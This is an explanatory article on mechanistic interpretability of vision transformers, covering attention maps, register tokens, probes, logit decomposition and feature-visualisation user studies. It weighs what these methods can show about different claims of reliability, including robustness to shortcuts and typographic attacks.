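# Mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers and what it can establish about reliability

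## How a vision transformer works and what a claim of reliability asserts

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Engineers use ViTs to classify photographs and video, read medical scans and help steer cars. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a network's outputs by finding what its internal parts compute, and test the explanation by changing those parts. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from studies of convolutional networks, the older image models that slide small filters across a picture, and many of its current methods come from work on language models. Whether these methods can show that a ViT is reliable depends on what happens inside the network and on what "reliable" means, which varies considerably between speakers.

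### One photograph, from pixels to logits

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 divides an image into square patches. The "B" stands for the base size and the "16" for the width of a patch in pixels. The design comes from a Google paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied a standard transformer to images with as few changes as possible. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of width $P$. A colour photograph of a Border collie standing in a field, 224 pixels on each side, therefore gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches.

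Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into the patch's token, a vector whose length, $D$, also happens to be 768. The network puts one more token at the front, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects the information used to produce the output. It then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because attention on its own ignores order. The network has to learn during training that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, because the design doesn't encode this.

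The tokens now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token separately. Write $z_{\ell-1}$ for the table of 197 token vectors that enters layer $\ell$. Then

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

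MSA is multi-head self-attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The state halfway through the layer is $z'_\ell$, and the state at its end is $z_\ell$. The addition in each line means that each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, instead of overwriting its input. Every later block takes its input from that sum.

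Inside the attention block, 12 heads work in parallel. With $u = \mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})$, one head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(u) = AV$$

where $Q = uW_Q$, $K = uW_K$ and $V = uW_V$ are the queries, keys and values. The three $W$ matrices are learned, $K^\top$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged, and $D_h = 768/12 = 64$ is the length of each query, key and value. The product $QK^\top$ scores every token's query against every token's key, and the division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ keeps those scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The entry $A_{ij}$ is therefore the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$. So $A$ fixes where information comes from, and $V$ fixes what gets moved. The block sets the 12 results side by side, multiplies them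 by one more learned matrix and adds the product to the stream. The MLP then widens each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth threshold function called GELU, and narrows the result back to 768.

Because every update is an addition, the final state of the class token is itself a sum:

$$z_{12}^{\mathrm{cls}} = z_0^{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

Here $z_0^{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add to it. Each $a_\ell$ is the sum of contributions from 12 heads. Leaving constant offsets aside, the full sum has 157 terms, one for the starting vector, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLPs. A last normalisation and a linear layer convert the sum into logits, one score per class. A model trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled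 photographs, has 1,000 logits. The model's answer is the class with the highest logit, such as "Border collie".

An analyst can hold the last normalisation fixed and calculate exactly how much each of the 157 terms adds to the collie logit. But these amounts can be a misleading explanation of the logit. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing directly and still be essential, because later blocks take its output as input.

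### How training and input change the model

A supervised ViT learns from images with class labels. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The method needs a lot of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, while their largest model, trained first on 303 million images, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Because labels are the only training signal, anything in the picture that helps to predict the label can end up in the model's features, whether or not it belongs to the object.

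CLIP replaces the labels with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs they had collected. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowers it for every mismatched pair. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so a user writes the class names and the text encoder turns them into vectors. The similarity between image and name serves as the logit, so the score depends on the wording as well as the picture. The image encoder can be a ViT or a convolutional network, and some of the best-known findings about CLIP concern the convolutional version.

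DINO uses neither labels nor text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Because the class token isn't trained to predict labels, a DINO model has no logit for "dog" until someone fits a classifier on top. A linear classifier on DINO's ViT-B/16 reached 78.2% on ImageNet. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compressed it into smaller ones. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of models on ultrasound, the training set held 1.689 billion images from Instagram. The same paper lists the compressed ViT-B/16 at 86 million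 parameters, the same as the original DINO ViT-B/16.

A simple way to turn video into tokens is to cut every frame into patches. For 16 frames, this gives 16 × 196 = 3,136 tokens. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) also uses "tubelets", blocks that span several frames. A clip of $T$ frames, cut into blocks of $t$ frames by $h$ by $w$ pixels, gives $\lfloor T/t \rfloor \cdot \lfloor H/h \rfloor \cdot \lfloor W/w \rfloor$ tokens, with each fraction rounded down. Blocks of 2 × 16 × 16 turn 16 frames into 1,568 tokens, the figure *PriVi* (2025), a study of primate behaviour, reports for the video model V-JEPA. This is eight times as many tokens as a still image has, and because attention compares every token with every other, it requires roughly 64 times as many comparisons. To reduce computation, some ViViT variants apply attention separately within and across time steps.

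Each tubelet token also mixes two frames before any attention takes place, so an analyst who alters one token alters both frames. Recent video models are large. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of up to a billion parameters to predict the representation of hidden blocks, using more than a million hours of video. *OmniRAS* (2026) adapts successors to these encoders, with 40 and 48 layers, to surgical video.

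### Features, circuits and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), whose account most later work follows, identifies a feature with a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A neuron is one number in that layer's output. In the convolutional network InceptionV1, the paper found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Naming a feature takes judgement, more so in images than in text. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

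Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, also from InceptionV1, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that this makes connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolkit for this research, gives the usual explanation that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the meanings by re-expressing activations in a much larger dictionary.

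A circuit is a subset of the model's parts or connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 takes inputs from window features at the top of its receptive field and wheel features at the bottom. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes the standard version in language models as a minimal set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, while earlier work on vision used neurons, channels or features. A circuit made of heads can correctly show where a computation happens without showing what the heads represent.

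A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to recognize. If most of the collies in a training set stand on grass, a model can score well by responding partly to green texture, but it will do worse on a collie in a kitchen. A similar problem in video is scene bias, where a model infers the action from the setting. For example, it might label a clip "swimming" because the clip shows a pool.

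A typographic attack places text in an image so that the model names the written word instead of the object. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this weakness while studying neurons in CLIP. OpenAI describes one neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and dollar signs laid over a photograph of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank. Handwriting on paper often worked too. In one of the paper's examples, a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times was classified as an iPod, with a probability of 95.5% against 0.2% for meerkat. These experiments used convolutional versions of CLIP, so they do not by themselves give the error rate of a ViT.

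### Why a heatmap is not a mechanism

Heatmaps are the most familiar way of explaining an image classifier. One common method takes the derivative of the logit for a class such as collie with respect to each pixel, and colours the pixels where a small change would affect the logit most. Another displays the attention weights from the class token to the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mapped attention in their own model and concluded that it attends to regions relevant to the class.

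Suppose the map for the collie highlights the head. One model might produce that map by combining ears, eyes and snout, and another by responding to black-and-white fur. The two models would respond differently to a black-and-white cat, but the collie map would not reveal this. Maps of attention weights are even less informative, because they show the weights $A$ and leave out the values $V$.

An attention map that neatly outlines an object is poor evidence about how a classifier decides, as DINO shows. Its attention outlines objects far better than that of a supervised ViT. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites an overlap with the true outlines of 45.9 against 27.3 on the Jaccard index, where 100 is a perfect match. Yet DINO produces those outlines without classifying anything, and in tests by Caron and colleagues a small supervised ViT classified ImageNet slightly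 better than a DINO model of the same size, with 79.8% accuracy against 77.0%. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes a further problem for CLIP, which is that standard maps cover a single input, while CLIP's score comes from an image and a text together.

Covering patches and measuring the change in score is better because it is an intervention, but it intervenes only on pixels. A mechanistic explanation identifies an intermediate part of the model, describes what it carries and predicts the effect of changing it. Olah and colleagues' standard is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In a small example from Joseph, replacing the class-token activation in one head of layer 11 of a ViT switched the answer from tabby cat to Border collie. The head plainly matters for that input, but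 Joseph lists it as an open problem whether the head does the same job on other pictures of cats and dogs.

### Five claims of reliability

People who call a vision model reliable may mean any of the following:

1. In a given decision, the model used the right evidence.
2. A known shortcut is absent from the model.
3. Accuracy holds under a stated distribution shift, that is, on inputs that differ in a stated way from those used for training or testing.
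4. Accuracy holds under attack, when someone alters the inputs in order to cause errors.
5. The rate of serious failure in a stated use is below a stated bound.

To show that the collie decision used the right evidence, an analyst has to show that it depended on the dog. Removing what the model computed from the dog should lower the score, while removing what it computed from the field should not. The analyst also has to compare these results with random removals of the same size, since any damage may lower the score. Finding information about the dog somewhere in the model is not enough. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues on models that answer questions about images, which can register the relevant cue without making full use of it. Even a clear result from the removal test applies only to the one photograph tested.

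It is harder to show that a model does not use a shortcut, because that is a claim about every image in some population. Good evidence would include tests on photographs that separate the cue from the label (collies on carpet, other breeds on grass) and a search inside the model for anything that carries the cue to the output. The same search should also find the shortcut in a model deliberately trained to use it. Otherwise, finding nothing is weak evidence. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and never found one, although they had noticed that the model could often recognise photographs taken there. Even if a model does not rely on grass, it may still rely on another cue, such as collars.

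A claim of reliability under distribution shift asserts that $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)=y] \ge a$, meaning that the model $f$ is correct at least a fraction $a$ of the time on images $x$ with true labels $y$ drawn from the new conditions $Q$. The direct way to test this is to measure accuracy on a labelled sample from $Q$. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP, used without further training, is much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy, and Siméoni and colleagues list robustness to shift among the strengths of training without labels. Readers can rely on either statement only if $Q is specified, because accuracy on sketches doesn't measure accuracy in fog. Knowledge of the mechanism can suggest which shift to test. For example, if an attention head responds to grass, researchers could test the model on images with snow instead.

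Under attack the average gives way to the worst case. For each image there is a set $S(x)$ of permitted alterations, and the model has to be correct on all of them:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x')=y \ \text{for every}\ x' \in S(x)\right] \ge a$$

where $P$ is the ordinary distribution of images. A proof that covers the whole set would settle the matter. Short of that, the evidence is a record of determined attempts by people who know how the model works, and such a record can only flatter the model, because an attack that nobody tried might have succeeded. CLIP shows how far apart this claim and the previous one can lie. The same family of models that did well on sketches, cartoons and statues gave way to a pen and a piece of paper, and OpenAI traces the attack to the model's very ability to read text robustly.

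A bound on serious failures limits how often they occur for a given amount of use, such as per thousand scans or per million kilometres. High overall accuracy does not establish such a bound, because a model can be right 99% of the time and still make most of its errors on pedestrians. The evidence needed is a count of failures over representative use, with enough use to support the bound statistically. A model might meet the bound while relying on a shortcut, if the cue is reliable wherever the model is used. For example, a collie detector might rely on grass in the background but run only on sheep farms, where the collies are always on grass. An analyst who finds this shortcut learns how the detector could fail, but still needs to know how often collies appear off grass to estimate how often it will.

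## What can be read from a model without changing it

The easiest way to gather evidence about a ViT is to run it normally and record what its parts compute. An analyst can see where the class token draws its information from, train a small classifier on the activations, convert the activations into class scores, or split the final score among the parts that produced it. These methods show what information a model holds and where, but on their own they can't show that the output depends on it. Most of the studies below therefore also altered the model or the image to check.

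### Attention maps and register tokens

To draw the usual attention map, an analyst runs the collie photograph through the model and takes the class token's row of the attention table $A$ in the last layer. The analyst averages that row over the 12 heads and drops the class token's weight on itself, which leaves 196 numbers. These are laid over the photograph as a 14 × 14 grid to show which patches the class token weighted most heavily.

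*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported a defect in these maps. In DINOv2, the successor to DINO, the maps contained a few extremely bright patches, often in plain background. The bright patches belonged to tokens whose vectors had roughly ten times the usual norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens were outliers of this kind. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

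Darcet and colleagues studied what the outlier tokens held by training linear probes, which are linear models that predict a property from a token's vector. The probes correctly predicted the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8% of the time. Outliers held more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft, a classifier given a single token per image reached 79.1% accuracy with an outlier and 17.1% with an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image, and discard the local content.

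The fix was to give the model spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose. Registers correspond to no part of the image, start from learned vectors, and are discarded at the end. DINOv2 models trained with four registers had no outliers, and their ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The success rate of LOST, which locates objects using a model's features, rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark. Registers also removed the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but LOST did slightly worse.

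Adding registers in this way requires retraining the model. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided that by finding where the outliers come from. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they appear after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier positions. The researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the chosen patch, while the same edit to random neurons had little effect. They also moved the outliers out of the image and into an added token that started as a vector of zeros. This raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers.

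Switching the neurons off reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the apparent noise in the map was necessary to the computation. Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. Moving the outliers onto the written text cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text worked about as well, at 7.6%, and both defences need a text detector to find the writing.

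Later work has complicated the original account. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings on the largest DINOv2 model, but also found outliers in several small models. In DINOv2-L, they found patches that drew heavy attention without an unusual norm. They consider the origin of the artefacts unexplained. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), registers move the excess attention to the added tokens rather than removing it.

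People usually take the cleaned-up attention map to show how the model combines its patches into a summary of the image. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this by letting the class token attend only to patches, or only to registers, in the last layer. The patches alone nearly reproduced the normal output in the two smaller DINOv2 models, but not in the largest. For one image, the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full output was −0.0092, so the two were essentially unrelated. The map looked clean because much of the relevant information had moved to tokens that the map leaves out.

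*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different map, which scores each patch by its similarity to the class token. In a supervised ViT, the top-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, and adding registers didn't help (41.5%). The figure for a convolutional network was 68.4%. Yet masking the top-scoring half of the patches in the input did not reduce the ViT's accuracy, while masking low-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The paper attributes this to "lazy aggregation", in which training spreads information about the object into the many background tokens. If so, a high-scoring background patch need not mean that the model relies on the background's pixels.

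### What a successful probe shows

A probe can test for any property that someone has labelled. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model registers grass. She runs labelled photographs through the frozen model, records the activation $h$ of the class token at some layer, and fits

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

on some of the images, where $\hat{p}$ holds the probabilities of "grass" and "no grass". High accuracy on the remaining images means that a linear rule can recover the presence of grass from $h$. As Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, point out, this approach can't find properties that nobody thought to label.

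The probe also can't show that the model uses grass to recognise collies. The analyst trained $W$ and $b$ herself, but the model's later layers have their own weights and may not use the direction the probe found. A residual stream of 768 numbers can easily contain information that doesn't affect the logits.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task by itself. Control tasks, a method from research on language models, test for this by keeping the inputs and replacing the labels with arbitrary ones. For example, a probe might sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into animals and objects. For the control, the analyst assigns each class to group A or group B by coin toss, trains a second probe on those groups, and tests it on new photographs of the same classes. If the first probe scores 95% and the second 90%, the probe can memorise almost any grouping, and the 95% is weak evidence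 that the model separates animals from objects. The difference between the scores, here 5 points, is the probe's selectivity. High selectivity is stronger evidence that the distinction is in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Probing a network with random weights or the model's earliest layer also provides a useful baseline. On one set of bowling videos, a probe scored 100% from layer 0, so its success at later layers was uninformative.

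### Projecting tokens into class space

A classifier already contains a linear readout, which is the matrix that turns the final class token into logits. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, a NeurIPS paper, applied this matrix to every token at every layer. For a token $x$ and class matrix $E$, the product $Ex$ gives one score per class. The authors then measured how high the correct class ranked:

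$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes that score above the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. If "Border collie" comes third out of 1,000, then $k = 2$ and $r = 0.998$.

The scores rose with depth in all seven models. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 67% of the image tokens ranked the correct class first, although training had applied the matrix only to the class token. At least one image token did so in 97.45% of images, while the model classified 85.69% correctly. So in at least 11.8% of images, some token ranked the correct class first and the model still misclassified the image. Some of those tokens may have been right by luck, since each image has many, but the gap illustrates how information can be present in a model without determining its output.

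Vilas and colleagues also found that 56.24% of background tokens in ViT-B/32 ranked the correct class first. When they removed the object's tokens from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still did. The background alone was often enough to suggest the class, as one would expect if the model had learned shortcuts such as associating grass with collies. This doesn't establish that the background changes the decision when the object is in view.

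The same paper compared its method with probes trained separately for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32. At some layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the projection did. But when tokens were removed in order of their probe scores, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision. A ranking based on the class projection, which used gradients to estimate how much extra attention to each token would help the correct class, worked much better. Removing up to 60% of the tokens, least important first by this ranking, did not reduce accuracy.

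Unlike probes, projection assumes that an early layer encodes classes in the same directions as the last one, so a low score may mean only that the early layer encodes the information differently. Projection also needs a classification matrix, which DINO lacks.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The class token's final state is a sum of 157 terms, so its logits are sums as well. Write $u_k$ for one of those terms and $w_c$ for the row of the class matrix that belongs to class $c$. Then

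$$\mathrm{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_k \frac{w_c \cdot \left(\gamma \odot (u_k - \bar{u}_k)\right)}{\sigma}$$

The last normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by the spread $\sigma$ and rescales each entry by a learned vector $\gamma$. In the formula, $\bar{u}_k$ is the mean entry of $u_k$, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $b_c$ collects the constants. The split is exact as long as $\sigma$ is held at its value for this image.

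A small example is a model with two heads, one MLP and vectors of length two, in which normalisation only divides by 2. Its class vectors are (2, 1) for "Border collie" and (0, 2) for "tabby cat".

| Term | Vector | Collie logit | Tabby logit | Collie minus tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Head A | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Head B | (−1, 2) | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
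| MLP | (1, −1) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | (3, 3) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The model predicts "Border collie" over the cat by a margin of 1.5. Head B adds nothing to the collie logit but adds 2 to the cat logit, which reduces the margin by 2. Breaking down the collie logit alone would miss this effect, so it is often more useful to break down the difference between two logits. The table covers only direct effects, and removing head A could also change the MLP's row.

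### Describing CLIP's heads in words

In CLIP, the contributions lie in the same space as text, so an analyst can compare them with sentences. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector by layer $\ell$, head $h$ and token $i$. Leaving normalisation aside, each piece is

$$c_{\ell,h,i} = P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\,z_i^{\ell-1}$$

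where $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, $z$ is that token's vector, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ projects the result into the space shared with text. Unlike an attention map, this includes what the head moved as well as where it came from. Summed over heads and layers and compared with a class name, the pieces give a heatmap that outlined objects better than raw attention did, with an average overlap of 54.5% against 43.8%.

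The TextSpan algorithm describes a head using the head's contributions on many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions written with ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the contributions, removes that direction from the data, and repeats. In CLIP's ViT-L, it produced a list of colours for one head in layer 22, counts ("Image with four people") for one in layer 23, and places for one in layer 21. Replacing the output of every head in the last four layers with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and everything else with averages, gave an ImageNet accuracy of 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

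Many other heads have no clear role. TextSpan returns a list of descriptions for any head, whether or not the list is coherent, and it can choose only from the descriptions in its pool. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, which is a reason to expect heads that mix several concepts. The method also takes work to extend to other models. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note that the simple sum doesn't carry over directly to designs that restrict attention to windows or grids.

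Gandelsman and colleagues tested their labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. For each head they had labelled as a location head, they replaced its direct contribution with an average. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. This intervention is much better evidence of a shortcut than the labels alone. But removing ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so only about 15 of the 25 points can be credited to the labels. In the larger ViT-H, accuracy on the worst combination reached only 43.3%. The method reduced a known shortcut in these models but did not show that any of them was free of it.

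### From colours to abstract concepts

Vision researchers often say that early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers detect parts, and late layers detect whole objects and classes. Järve and colleagues cite many studies that support this as a broad trend. They also tracked features through training and found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can shift, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers.

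*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* found a more gradual transition than is usually described. The researchers hypothesised that CLIP and DINOv2 recognise concepts with no fixed appearance, such as "angry", through concrete stand-ins, such as fire or an upset face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and trained transcoders, sparse networks that imitate each MLP using a large dictionary of features. They labelled those features by how well their activations matched an AI model's annotations of the icons, then traced the features' estimated contributions back from the logit.

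Perceptual features, such as colours and shapes, had the largest share at every depth in CLIP. The shares of object, abstract and text features grew gradually towards the output. The study had no separate category for parts. When an icon contained writing, CLIP used a distinct route from perceptual features to text features, which was much weaker in DINOv2. Human judges found a specific relation between the concrete feature and the abstract concept in 74.6% of the strong links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. However, the procedure could label a feature only with things that the annotations listed in that icon. This makes the paths easier to read, but it may also make the features look more sensible than they are.

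To test causation, the researchers added noise to CLIP features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, the negative log-probability of the correct concept rose by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the traced contribution they disturbed. A rise of 1.45 means the probability fell to roughly a quarter of its original value. Adding noise to the same number of features outside the traced circuit raised the negative log-probability by at most 0.0058. However, the researchers did not match the two sets of features for activity, and about 95% of the transcoder's features are inactive on any one image, so some of the difference may come from comparing active features with inactive ones. They also chose the paths by strength, not by label, so the result is better evidence that the paths matter than that "fire" specifically leads to "angry".

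A second experiment kept only the traced circuit and removed every other feature. The logit fell almost as low as it did with all features removed. Restoring the most active 4% of the features outside the circuit brought the logit back to 98% of its normal value, while a random circuit of the same size recovered less than a quarter with the same restoration. The traced features were necessary for the prediction, but the readable path from fire to anger left out other features that the prediction also depended on.

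## Feature visualisation and the experiments that tested it

Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates a chosen unit of the model as strongly as possible. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network or any other direction in activation space. Attention maps, probes and logit splits instead start from an image and record what the model does with it. Researchers introduced this search, also called activation maximisation, in 2009, and for about a decade people judged the resulting images mostly by eye.

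### From noise to a legible picture

Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation on an image $x$. The analyst starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter $f(x)$, and changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises $f(x)$. The analyst repeats the last two steps up to a few thousand times, keeping the model's weights fixed.

On its own this usually produces something like static, a fine pattern that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. So the analyst adds a regulariser, which favours images that people can read:

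$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_k \Big[ f(a_k(x)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(a_k(x)) \Big]$$

TV is total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises fine detail. Each $a_k$ is a random alteration of the image, such as a small shift. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel will score badly once it is shifted.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used essentially this objective for ViTs. A unit in a ViT has a separate value at every patch, so they maximised the sum over patches, $f(x) = \sum_p A_{\ell,p,i}$, where $A_{\ell,p,i}$ is entry $i$ of the vector at patch $p$ in layer $\ell$. They first tried the queries, keys and values of the attention heads and got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. The 3,072 numbers inside each MLP, taken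 just after the GELU, gave much clearer images. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the model has to pack several concepts into each of the 768 numbers elsewhere, but can spread them out in the wider MLP space. They did not test this explanation directly, but the method worked on 38 models.

The method itself also affects the picture, though. Besides shifting the image, Ghiasi and colleagues randomly rescaled its colours and added strong random noise to every pixel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, argue that the noise effectively turns the procedure into a random search through images, and they found that the pictures became unintelligible again without it. They therefore left ViTs out of their own tests of synthetic images.

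The penalty on fine detail may also remove part of what a unit detects from the visualisation, because some units seem to respond to patterns people can barely see. The evidence for this is that tiny pixel changes can flip a classifier's prediction.

Some later methods keep the generated images close to real photographs. MACO, from 2023, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO with 174 participants on two convolutional networks and a ViT, in which both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people chose the right image. *VITAL* (2025) brings the statistics of the generated image closer to those of real images and also includes user studies, but leaves a version designed for ViTs to future work. Because some of the realism comes from the method, a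 realistic picture is not by itself better evidence about the unit, though people may well find it easier to name.

### Photographs as the baseline

Another method, which takes much less computation, is to run a large set of photographs through the model and show the ones that activate the unit most. But photographs show many features together. For a unit that detects feathers, these will be pictures of birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky behind. Synthetic images were supposed to solve this by showing only what activates the unit.

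Ghiasi and colleagues used both synthetic images and photographs that strongly activated each unit. One unit's synthetic image looked like gravel, and the photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road. A patch-by-patch map showed high activation on the road but not on the lizard, which supports the "gravel" reading. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early-layer features of ViTs seem uninterpretable at first but make sense at the level of single patches. One such feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside one patch.

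Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic feature visualisations with natural photographs by asking people to predict activations. Each trial concerned one channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

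A second experiment, with 23 participants, reproduced the result and varied the display. With a single reference image, the scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. So the synthetic images carried some information about a unit, but less than the photographs did.

One objection is that this task doesn't test the claimed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If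 the reference images show that the unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, a participant should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

The study used 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five main conditions, and two of the researchers took part as experts. Crowd workers scored about 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture. With no reference images, they scored 60%. A simple rule, choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, scored 63%. The experts scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Synthetic images matched photographs in this task, but mainly because no type of reference image helped much.

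### Larger models and harder questions

Larger models might be easier to interpret, since with more units, each unit could respond to a single feature. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million (a convolutional network) and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. Two were ViTs, tested with photographs only. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

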